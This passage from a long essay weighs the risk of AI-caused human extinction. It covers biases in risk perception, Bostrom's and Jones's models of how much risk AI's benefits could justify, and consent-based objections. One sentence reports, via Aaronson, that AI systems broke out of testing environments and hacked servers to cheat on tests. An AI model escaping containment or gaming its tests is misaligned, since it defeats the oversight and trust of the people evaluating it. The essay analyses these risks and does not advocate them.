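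People who switched from flying to driving for safety after September 11 were almost certainly mistaken. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan of the University of Michigan calculated that attacks on that scale would have had to happen about once a month to make flying as dangerous as driving. Few people would accept a much higher chance of death to avoid being murdered, even if they thought murder was a worse way to die than a road accident.

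The number of deaths is less certain. In 2009 Jenny Su and colleagues found that road deaths had risen mainly in the Northeast, and that the increase did not match changes in how far people drove. Drivers in fatal crashes there were more often under the influence of alcohol or drugs, so Su's team suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied in 2012 that deaths had risen most in the states where driving had risen most, and that these states tended to have more highways and more cars per person.

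A rough calculation also casts doubt on the highest estimates of how many people died because they drove instead of flying after the September 11 attacks. Americans flew roughly 500 billion miles a year on domestic routes before the attacks. If this fell by an eighth in the following year, and everyone who stayed off a plane drove the whole distance alone, they would have driven about 62 billion extra miles. At the 2001 rate of about 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, some 940 more people would have died. The number was probably lower, because many people shared cars or stayed at home. Some of those who drove did so because of long security queues or cancelled flights, not fear. Dread may well have caused hundreds of deaths, but estimates of 1,600 or more probably include deaths with other causes.

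The error is clear in this case because both ways of travelling had long safety records and led to the same kind of harm. A person deciding how much to fear AI has no such pair of records to compare. The case still shows that people who avoid a danger they dread may take on risks that get less attention.

### Catastrophic scale and novelty

One way to tell a bias from a reason is to imagine two hazards with the same probability, severity and moral features, and equally good evidence about each. If someone still fears one more than the other, nothing justifies the extra fear, so it is a bias.

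Catastrophic scale often passes this test because it affects how severe the outcome is. If there were a ten percent chance that everyone on Earth would die, each person would face the same risk of death as from a disease certain to kill a random tenth of the population. The expected number of deaths is about 800 million either way. But after the disease, more than seven billion people would be left to raise the orphans and rebuild, so a person who fears extinction more is responding to a real difference.

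The case is weaker for smaller disasters. A flood that kills 200 people in one valley may also destroy a community and overwhelm its hospital. If 200 strangers from across the country die in one plane crash, it's harder to say why their deaths are worse than 200 deaths on separate roads. One possible reason is that a large accident can reveal a danger that people didn't know about. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island killed nobody directly, but it showed that engineers had overlooked ways a reactor could fail. People then have reason to react more strongly because they have new evidence about future accidents, but their reaction should fade if investigators find and fix the fault.

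Novelty can indicate how good the evidence about a risk is. A machine that has run without a failure for 300 hours might still fail fairly often, whereas one that has done so for three million hours almost certainly doesn't. People have good reason to be warier of the first machine, even if both eventually prove equally safe. But novelty is not itself evidence of danger. New aircraft are generally safer than old ones, and someone who avoided a new food additive but ate an old one with no better test results would be biased.

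If people were wary of AI only because it was new, their fear should fade as they got used to it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys found no improvement in Americans' views of AI science and scientists between 2024 and 2025. In both years, AI scientists got their lowest score for unintended consequences. A year is a short time, but the result suggests that people object to carelessness as well as unfamiliarity.

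Familiarity can also mislead people. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years has learned a lot about how often it gets facts wrong, but much less about whether a far more capable system would stay under human control. If they now worry less about both, familiarity has reduced their worry about control without giving them much evidence about it.

### Personal control and fear itself

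Being in control sometimes lowers the probability of harm. A sober driver who keeps to the speed limit is safer than average, and can stop when the road is icy. But people tend to overrate this advantage. Carbone and colleagues asked participants to compare their risk from cyber threats with that of people of the same age and IT expertise. Most thought their own risk was lower, and the effect was stronger among IT workers. Some of them must have been right, but a group can't be safer on average than people just like its members.

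Giving up control can make people safer. Airline passengers are better off having no say in how the plane flies, because the pilot knows what to do and they don't. So a lack of personal control is a poor guide to danger unless it also means that nobody competent is in control. Surveys often combine these two conditions, because Slovic's scale asks whether the person exposed can control the risk. The difference matters for AI. Citizens who fear AI because they can't influence it are in the same position as airline passengers. But if they fear that the developers themselves could lose control, their concern is about probability, and better evidence could confirm or remove it.

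Lack of control can also matter morally, because it often means that somebody else has imposed the risk. Whether imposed risks call for stricter limits is a question about consent, which we can't settle by estimating probabilities.

Fear is harder to classify because it is a harm as well as a judgment. Suppose a town lies next to a waste store that is perfectly safe, but a thousand residents lose sleep over it. Their distress is a real harm, and the government should take it into account. That does not mean it should spend millions on thicker walls. If honest information would calm the residents for much less money, it should try that first. The residents also cannot cite their fear as evidence that the store is dangerous, because that would count it twice, once as a harm and once as a reason to expect further harm.

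Fear sometimes reflects knowledge that a person can't put into words, as when an experienced firefighter senses that a floor is about to collapse. It is reasonable to trust such feelings when the person has had many chances to learn from being right or wrong. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AI catastrophes, so a gut feeling that AI is safe or dangerous is weak evidence.

### Fear of AI and calm about it

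The features that people dread therefore give some support to the fear of AI extinction. The scale of the harm is a reason to demand a much lower probability than for smaller harms, and the lack of a track record is a reason to distrust confident estimates, including low ones. Vivid films about killer robots are not evidence that AI is dangerous, so someone who learned to fear AI from a film may still be right but needs other grounds for thinking so.

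Biases can explain calm about AI risk as easily as they can explain dread. No AI catastrophe has happened, so people have none to remember. Feelings also respond poorly to very large numbers. In an experiment from the 1990s, people would pay on average $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Someone who responded to human deaths in the same way would find eight billion hardly more alarming than eight million. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that most people favor strong regulation of AI but rank the issue low compared with other public concerns.

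Liking AI can have a similar effect. Weber's students saw little risk in activities they expected to benefit from, and *Perception Gaps* cites research that found the same pattern for technologies. There is no good reason to expect useful technologies to be safer, since societies have little cause to keep a dangerous one that is useless. Someone who finds an AI assistant helpful at work may conclude that advanced AI is safe, although the assistant's helpfulness is very little evidence about the risk of losing control.

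Some differences in worry can be reasonable. *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey that linked women's higher ratings of AI risk to their greater aversion to risk in general and their greater exposure to the risks of AI. Greater exposure is a good reason to worry more. Greater aversion to risk is an error only if everyone should have the same risk attitude, which Buchak denies.

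People can try a version of the nuclear experiment on themselves. Someone who fears AI can imagine a less dramatic hazard, such as a slow chemical change in the oceans, with the same chance of killing everyone and equally uncertain evidence. If they would worry much less about the oceans, part of their fear comes from the idea of AI and not from the risk. Someone who is calm about AI can imagine that astronomers disagree about an approaching asteroid, and that their median estimate of its chance of ending human life is five percent. If they would want governments to make deflecting it their top priority, they need to explain why a similar estimate for AI doesn't worry them. They may trust the AI researchers' estimates less than the astronomers', which would be a disagreement about the evidence. Or they may say that the asteroid has no benefits, in which case their calm depends on how much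 good they expect AI to do.

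## How much risk can the benefits of AI justify?

Under the threshold formula, a large enough benefit could justify a risk that no airline would be allowed to take. Published figures for the highest extinction risk worth accepting for the benefits of AI range from about 2 percent to 97 percent. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how long people would live if AI went well.

### Bostrom's surgery

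The highest figure comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to spread the fear of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom thinks building such a system is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison opponents often make, because the roulette player risks death for nothing. A patient with severe heart disease has only a small chance of dying on any given day, but the chances add up. An operation might kill the patient immediately or give them many more years. Bostrom argues that humanity is in the same position, because about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone alive now will be dead within decades even if nobody builds superintelligence. This is also his answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called their book on superintelligence *If Anyone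 Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

His simplest model has two options, launching a superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it works, Bostrom supposes, it will find treatments that keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

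(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or p < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97 percent.

If a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent, still more than three times the risk on Harris's plane. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would be 67 percent.

People vary widely around these averages. For a gain of 20 years, an 80-year-old with eight years left should accept a risk of up to 71 percent, but a 20-year-old with sixty years left should accept no more than 25 percent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

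### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone surgery until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's model of this choice, safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5 percent of people die each year before the launch (which matches an average of 40 years left). The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the model's advice is to launch at once. The table applies the formula to three levels of initial risk.

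| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 10% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 26 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 90% | 1 year | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Suppose the initial risk is 10 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year reduces the risk by one percentage point, but 2.5 percent of people die during that year, so waiting does more harm than good. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the same research reduces it by five points in the first year. Waiting is then worthwhile for nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. There is little point in waiting for very slow research, and very fast research needs only a short wait.

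However, the model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76 percent of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of the rate Bostrom uses. His rate gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are not yet old. At a risk of 10 percent, waiting makes sense with Bostrom's death rate only if research cuts the risk by at least 20 percent a year. With the actual rate, 6 percent a year is enough, and research that cuts the risk by a tenth each year would justify a delay of a few years.

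The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. If they discount it by 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts about 5 percent as much as a year now. The 40 years are then worth about 18 present years and the 1,400 years about 33, so the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. In the example with a 50 percent initial risk, the best delay rises from nine years to eleven. But discounting can also favor an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people would want those improvements sooner.

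Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year of life less than the one before. He notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. But in the estimate he takes from health economics, the value of each extra year falls only slowly. Someone who fitted that estimate exactly would accept a 40 percent risk of immediate death to double their remaining years, and many people are probably more cautious than that.

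In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can study it directly and use it to help. The best time to pause is therefore just before its full release. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then wait some months or a few years.

This plan has two weak points. If today's leading companies are only a few months ahead of their rivals, as Bostrom says, they can't pause for long unless the rivals agree to pause too. The plan also assumes that researchers can study a dangerous system safely. In August 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that several AI systems had broken out of their testing environments and hacked into servers. They did so only to cheat on tests, but a more capable system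 that escaped during the pause could cause the catastrophe the pause was meant to prevent.

### Why money justifies less risk than longer life

The economist Charles Jones (2023) begins *The A.I. Dilemma* with a model of AI's effect on income. In it, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. He says he made up the 1 percent because he wants to see what the answer depends on.

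Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. A 1 percent chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, so an AI that brings 10 percent growth is worth that risk. As people get richer, the value they place on a year of life rises faster than their consumption. The risk is no longer worth taking once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

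How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of income makes people better off by the same amount, however rich they already are. The value of a year of life then rises slowly and reaches ten times consumption only after consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is

1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) = 33 percent.

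People with these preferences should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth. But this result depends heavily on the yearly risk of extinction. If that risk is 2 percent, it is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, which is more than the 10 percent gain, so they should never use the AI.

In a second model, Jones assumes that society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

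| How quickly extra money loses its value | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as fast as under logarithmic utility | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The first row's threshold is higher than the second's because in the second row, there is a limit to how much money can improve life. If being dead counts as 0 and an average American life today counts as 6, no amount of money can raise life above 7. Going straight from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of 1 − 6/7, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would gradually provide much of the same gain without AI, which halves the threshold to 7.1 percent. Jones finds the logarithmic results unappealing because they imply that people should accept almost any risk short of certain extinction for unlimited wealth.

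This limit does not apply to longer life, because a second century of good life can be worth as much as the first. In the last column, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. Jones also discounts the future by 1 percent a year. Adding the discount rate to the death rate gives 2 percent without AI and 1.5 percent with it, so a lifetime is worth 1/0.02 = 50 present years without AI and 1/0.015 = 67 with it. The longer life alone justifies a risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent.

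Although their headline figures differ, Bostrom and Jones both find that large risks can be worth taking if AI greatly extends life. The case for taking such risks is much weaker if AI brings only wealth, and it depends on people continuing to value extra money long after they are rich.

In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, published by the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones says his results are not recommendations. He adds that AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person. People in poor countries may also accept more risk than people in rich ones, because an extra thousand dollars does them more good.

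### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Few people state their own threshold, but Aaronson did in February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". By the threshold formula, a parameter of 0.02 would mean that he values the answers at about one forty-ninth of what the catastrophe would destroy.

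Some readers took the 2 percent as Aaronson's p(doom). He corrected them a few weeks later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but there he also put the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favored going ahead "with extreme caution". His Faust parameter is the most risk he would accept in exchange for the answers, not an estimate of the danger. If new evidence had raised his estimate to 10 percent, his Faust parameter could have stayed at 2 percent, and the answers alone would no longer have justified the risk.

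One of the benefits Aaronson hoped for in 2023 was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. The benefit in the threshold formula is only what a more dangerous system would add, so a proof people already have can't justify any further risk, and neither can any cure or invention that existing AI can provide.

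Aaronson has also become less sure that he wants solutions to the great problems. In August 2026 he asked himself whether he would want them if getting them meant destroying mathematics as something people do and teach to their children. In September he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that "the wild prophecies have come true".

### Would the benefits arrive, and for whom?

Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could stop people from aging, but this doubt changes the result of Bostrom's simplest model surprisingly little. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill everyone has only a one-in-ten chance of extending life to 1,400 years and otherwise changes nothing. Life expectancy after a safe launch is then 176 years, and the threshold is still 77 percent. Even with a one-in-a-hundred chance, the threshold is 25 percent.

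Doubt about the benefits lowers the risk they can justify much more if people also discount the future. At 3 percent a year, a one-in-ten chance of the longer life justifies a risk of only about 7 percent, which is less than the risk on Harris's plane. A one-in-a-hundred chance justifies less than 1 percent. So people who think the benefits are speculative also need to argue about the value of distant years. If a year of life in the thirty-third century counts as much as next year, even a small chance of living that long can outweigh a large risk of dying now.

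The calculation also ignores fairness. Averaged over everyone, giving the treatment to one person in ten for certain counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of giving it to everybody. The threshold is again 77 percent, although nine people in ten would be risking their lives for a treatment they would never get. Bostrom notes that p can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch kills. Under the model, it would then be acceptable to kill 90 percent of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, since average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140. Hardly anyone would accept that, so a higher life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

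### Other ways to get the benefits

The 97 percent threshold comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Hardly any critics of AI companies have to defend never launching, because most of the benefits would still be available after a delay. Jones likewise notes that his own models leave out the possibility of waiting while safety research lowers the risk.

Medicine might also slow aging without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would greatly change the advice. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years to launch superintelligence, since most people alive today could expect to live that long. But he treats this as a variation on the main model and doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Anyone who thinks it fairly likely should want a longer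 delay than he recommends in his main results.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful companies or into secret military programs. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden once the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't mean that the only options are to develop advanced AI now or never.

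### Häggström's reply and the people not yet born

All of Bostrom's figures count only people alive now. He leaves the interests of possible future people for later work and says that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this a "deniability clause". He complains that Bostrom can publish an argument for rushing ahead and then say that it merely follows from one perspective. Häggström finds the choice especially strange because Bostrom's earlier papers helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today.

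Häggström also objects that the model counts people's well-being but mostly leaves out what they want. He expects that the average person would think it crazy to be offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. An advocate of the model could reply that such people don't understand their own interests, but Häggström calls this paternalism. He also criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

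Bostrom has answered similar criticisms from other readers online. He thinks counting only existing people could be one part of a more plausible view, though he does not claim that it is correct or his own considered view. He thinks philosophers can usefully study one part at a time, as he did when his earlier papers took the opposite perspective. He also argues that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and not much more to living people in other countries. He grants that others may quote the paper as if it supported more than it does.

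Bostrom is right that governments don't act like longtermists, but people who care little about the year 5000 can still care a great deal about whether humanity dies out. Even a modest concern for future generations makes a large difference to how long a delay is justified. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The best delay in Bostrom's model is then nine years, which leaves a 19 percent risk at launch. People who would give up a tenth of their own expected years to make human survival more likely would be willing to wait almost twenty years, which would cut the risk to 6 percent.

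Counting future people does not always lower the extinction risk worth accepting to launch AI now rather than never. Jones describes a world in which the same number of people are born every year and AI would double each person's lifespan. Someone who adds up all the years of good life, without discounting, should accept a 50 percent chance of extinction for that benefit. But future people could have those longer lives even if the launch came fifty years later, and more of them would live if the delay made extinction less likely. Concern for future generations is therefore a strong reason to wait but a much weaker reason never to build the system. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.

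### When to board the plane

Harris's passengers lose nothing by staying at the airport. Suppose instead that each has 40 years to live and that the plane is going to the only hospital that can treat aging. With a ten percent chance of a crash, the flight raises their life expectancy if the treatment gives those who arrive more than 40/0.9 = 44.4 years, or about four and a half extra years. Passengers with the cautious risk function from Buchak's theory, who give a 90 percent chance of arriving a weight of only 81 percent, would need a little over nine extra years.

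The flight could also be reasonable if staying home were dangerous. If a war or an epidemic were going to kill more than ten percent of those who stayed, a passenger would be safer on the plane even if it offered no treatment. For AI, the equivalent would be a danger that superintelligence could prevent and that people could not otherwise avoid. Aaronson thought in 2023 that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century was much higher than 2 percent even without AI, because of nuclear war, climate change and other causes. He also thought that AI had not made such a catastrophe any less likely. Someone who agrees can count only the part of that danger that superintelligence would remove, if it went well, as a reason to build it.

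In either case, boarding now makes sense only if no safer flight is leaving soon. If mechanics can cut the risk of a crash by a tenth each year, it will fall from ten percent to nine in the first year. At today's death rates, fewer than one passenger in a hundred will die during that year. Most passengers should therefore wait, even if they care only about themselves. Those with less than a year to live would rather leave immediately, but everyone has to take the same plane.

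## Does it matter that the people exposed have not consented?

An airline can serve people who disagree about acceptable risk because each of them can decide whether to fly. Suppose a flight has a 4 percent chance of crashing, and three travellers would accept at most 1, 5 and 20 percent for the trip. The most cautious traveller stays behind and the other two board, so nobody takes a risk they find unacceptable. If all three had to take the flight, the most cautious would face four times the highest risk they accept. Only a flight with a risk of 1 percent or less would be acceptable to everyone.

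The lack of consent is one reason to set a stricter standard for AI than for risks that people choose. Nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe, so a risk that suits the average person will be too high for many others. On Bostrom's figures, an 80-year-old might gain from taking a risk that a 20-year-old should refuse.

Consent also shows that people think a risk is worth taking, as when passengers board a plane. Because they can refuse to fly, an airline that frightens them loses money, whereas an AI company can keep most of its profits while strangers bear most of the danger. Many people also believe that nobody may risk another person's life without permission, even at favorable odds. Starr's estimate that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones fits this belief, but we can't infer from it how much stricter the standard for involuntary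 risks should be.

### Hansson's right not to be exposed

Risk analysts usually approve of a risk if its total benefits outweigh its total harms. Hansson objects that this allows a benefit to one person to justify a danger to another. In one of his examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Releasing the gas would cause ten expected deaths, so an analyst who counts only deaths would send in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to expose one person to so much danger.

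In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson points out that mainstream economics treats individuals with much more respect than standard risk analysis does. The usual standard in economics does not let a government take money from rich people to benefit a poor person if the rich object. Standard risk analysis, however, lets those rich people expose the poor person to pollution against that person's will if the rich gain enough from it.

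Hansson proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed would stop all traffic, since a stranger's driving does not benefit a pedestrian. But people can exchange risks, as drivers do when they accept the danger from each other's driving. The exchange can also be indirect, as when people who live near one factory use the products of another. Such exchanges can still be unfair, because a society might expose its workers to great danger and leave them only slightly better off than they would be outside it. Hansson therefore requires that a risk be part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

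Careful driving passes this test. Cars kill roughly 7,000 American pedestrians a year, or about one person in 50,000, but most pedestrians also drive, take buses or buy goods that come by road. People who never drive benefit less, so they can fairly ask for safe crossings and low speed limits. Drunk driving fails the test because nobody is better off in a system that allows it.

A nuclear plant supplies a whole region with electricity but puts most of the danger on one town. Hansson's rule could allow this if the townspeople benefit from risks that other towns bear, and if they receive a fair share of the gains, perhaps through lower bills. It would not allow officials to put every dangerous plant next to a poor town. Britain gives a plant's neighbors similar protection by limiting their yearly risk of death, and the operator may not exceed that limit however much the rest of the country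 would gain.

AI has more trouble meeting Hansson's standard. The public can't expose an AI company's owners to a comparable danger in return, so the benefits have to justify the risk, and they must reach each person. A higher average life expectancy would not be enough if most people never received the treatments behind it. A company could come closer to meeting the standard by binding itself in advance to share any treatments and profits with everyone.

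Hansson's rule requires an arrangement to be fair and to benefit the person exposed, but it does not require that person's agreement. Someone who thinks people have authority over their own lives will find this insufficient.

### Thomson's roulette player

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that there is a general right against risk. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), she argues that people have a claim that others not harm them, even by accident. She imagines playing Russian roulette on a man called Smith, who never finds out. The gun doesn't fire, so Smith suffers no harm, but the act is clearly wrong.

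One possible explanation is that every imposed risk infringes a claim. On that view, a landowner who throws a log onto a highway infringes the claims of everybody who might conceivably trip over it, including a man in Hong Kong who could have changed his plans and flown home. If only high risks infringe claims, we have to say how high is too high. There is also no single harm whose probability we could compare with a limit, because someone who trips might get a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck.

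Thomson concludes that the roulette was wrong simply because it imposed a high risk that nothing in the circumstances justified. Throwing the log is different, because it puts each passer-by at little risk. It is wrong mainly because the law forbids it, and the law exists partly because the roads would become much more dangerous if everyone could dump debris on them.

On this view, a careful driver does nothing wrong by passing a pedestrian. If the brakes fail without warning and the car hits someone, the driver has infringed that person's claim but is not to blame. The same is true of a nuclear operator who follows the rules and still has an accident. An AI developer who accepts Hubinger's ten percent estimate is much more like the roulette player, with one bullet in ten chambers, and needs a very good justification. Bostrom replies that AI, unlike roulette, could bring great benefits. This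 is relevant, but the player in Thomson's example points the gun at someone else rather than at himself.

### What if every risk needed consent?

If people needed permission for every risk they impose, ordinary life would stop. Hansson notes that people could then veto each other's cars and coal fires. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast, which carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbor. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, argues that the problem seems to defeat a right against risk unless someone can explain where the morally relevant threshold lies.

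Smith describes two difficulties with thresholds. Suppose the limit is one in 500,000, and someone puts a single bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random and fires it at a sleeping neighbor. The risk is one in 600,000, which is below the limit, but the neighbor would surely be entitled to use force to prevent it. The second difficulty comes from the philosopher David McCarthy. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, where it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbor, or in a river, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people. A threshold between the two would favor the river, although the chemical would then have about a 63 percent chance of harming someone.

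AI raises the second difficulty on a larger scale. The superforecasters' estimate implies that each person has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in a given year. That is within the limit Britain sets for people living near a nuclear plant, but across eight billion people it amounts to 400,000 expected deaths a year.

McCarthy holds that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can make the infringement permissible. Smith replies that if wanting toast is a good enough reason to impose a risk, rights don't count for much. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that people have two rights that limit each other: a right not to face relevant risks without sufficient reason, and a limited right to do things that endanger others, because a general ban would leave them too little freedom. Smith suggests judging a risk partly by how abnormal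 the harm would be. A fatal toaster fire would call for an explanation, such as a faulty wire, whereas picking the loaded revolver would just be bad luck.

None of these answers makes it acceptable to run a ten percent risk of killing everyone. Hardly anybody needs the freedom to endanger the whole world, unlike the freedom to cook and travel. The problem of paralysis shows that we can't demand consent for every small risk, so an AI developer can use it as a defense only if the risk from AI is small, which brings the dispute back to how probable the catastrophe is.

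### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide what someone could reasonably reject, they compare the strongest objection any one person has to each option. They don't add up objections, so sparing any number of people a headache can't justify letting one person die. But they disagree about whether to measure an objection before or after the outcome of a risk is known.

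Johann Frick, who defended the first approach in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), uses an example that Rüger discusses in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with one paralyzed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Frick would use the second because it gives every child a better prospect beforehand. Someone who judges by the expected outcome would point out that about 1,000 children will then die, and that each of them has a stronger objection than a child with a paralyzed leg.

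Judging risks by the harm they end up causing could forbid much of ordinary life. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) imagines ten million people who never fly but live under flight paths. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so about ten will be hurt, and their injuries are worse than anything passengers would suffer by giving up flying. The same reasoning counts against driving, since cars are certain to kill someone. Endörfer answers that compensation can remove the objection. If $500,000 makes up for a farmer's injury, society can allow flights as long as it pays those who are injured. On Frick's approach, giving everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance would be equally good, because the expected value is the same. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a farmer who has lost an arm that the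 50 cents was full compensation.

A nuclear operator can compensate neighbors for lost homes and some illnesses, though not for their deaths. After an AI extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so any compensation would have to be paid beforehand. At $10 million per statistical life, compensation for a ten percent risk of death would be $1 million per person. For eight billion people, that is $8 quadrillion, or more than sixty years of the world's output. If the payments were a sixth as large, to reflect average incomes around the world, they would still take more than ten years of output. Realistically, the cures and wealth that AI might bring would have to serve as the compensation.

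The two approaches disagree less about AI extinction than about falling aircraft parts. Endörfer counts a harm at full strength only when it is almost certain that somebody will suffer it. A 10 percent chance of extinction means a 90 percent chance that nobody dies, so even someone who judges by outcomes might discount each person's objection. But if a launch were certain to kill an unknown tenth of humanity, someone who judges by outcomes would count the objections of 800 million people at full strength. Frick's approach would treat this case just like the 10 percent chance of extinction, because each person's prospects are the same.

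Rüger attacks Frick's approach with a similar case. A villain holds 26 hostages in opaque boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. He will either shoot at the weak box, killing whoever is inside, or shoot at the other 25, leaving those hostages with permanent scars. If life in full health is worth 10 and life with the scars 9.5, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if he shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view therefore implies that we should let one hostage die to spare the rest scars, which is the kind of trade contractualists wanted to forbid. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen suggests considering both the harms that actually occur and the risks people have to live under.

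### Surgery on everyone at once

A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably save their life. In Bostrom's analogy, the surgeon operates on all of humanity at once, including those who refuse. One reader objected that Bostrom's analysis ignores the patient's preferences and leaves the decision to a "utilitarian social planner". Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can inform a patient's decision without saying who should decide. That is true, but it means a gain in life expectancy gives people a reason to consent and does not replace their consent.

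Häggström insists on informed consent before anyone takes such a gamble. That can't mean unanimous consent, because among eight billion people somebody will object to almost anything. Public health is a closer comparison than surgery. A city that adds chlorine to its water prevents deadly infections but may slightly raise the risk of cancer, and it can't ask each resident separately. Most people accept this because the risk is tiny, everyone benefits, and those who object can buy bottled water. Launching an AI with a ten percent risk of extinction might benefit everyone, but the risk would not be tiny and nobody could opt out.

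Supporters of a launch can reply that a ban would also impose deaths without consent. Some people who are dying now would take the gamble, and a ban would remove what may be their only chance. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off, such as the very sick, favors an even earlier launch. Since neither launching nor banning has everyone's consent, lack of consent alone can't settle which to choose.

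Thomson thinks people have a claim not to be harmed by others, but no claim to be saved. If so, a developer whose system kills a healthy person infringes a claim, but a society that doesn't build the system in time to save a sick person does not. However, a ban also stops willing people from helping, rather like a guard who blocks an ambulance. Terminally ill patients object to this when regulators keep experimental drugs from them, and their objection is strong because such a drug mainly endangers the person who takes it. But if a patient's only cure involved filling the hospital with a gas that had a ten percent chance of killing everyone inside, the staff could rightly refuse to allow it, even if the patient then died.

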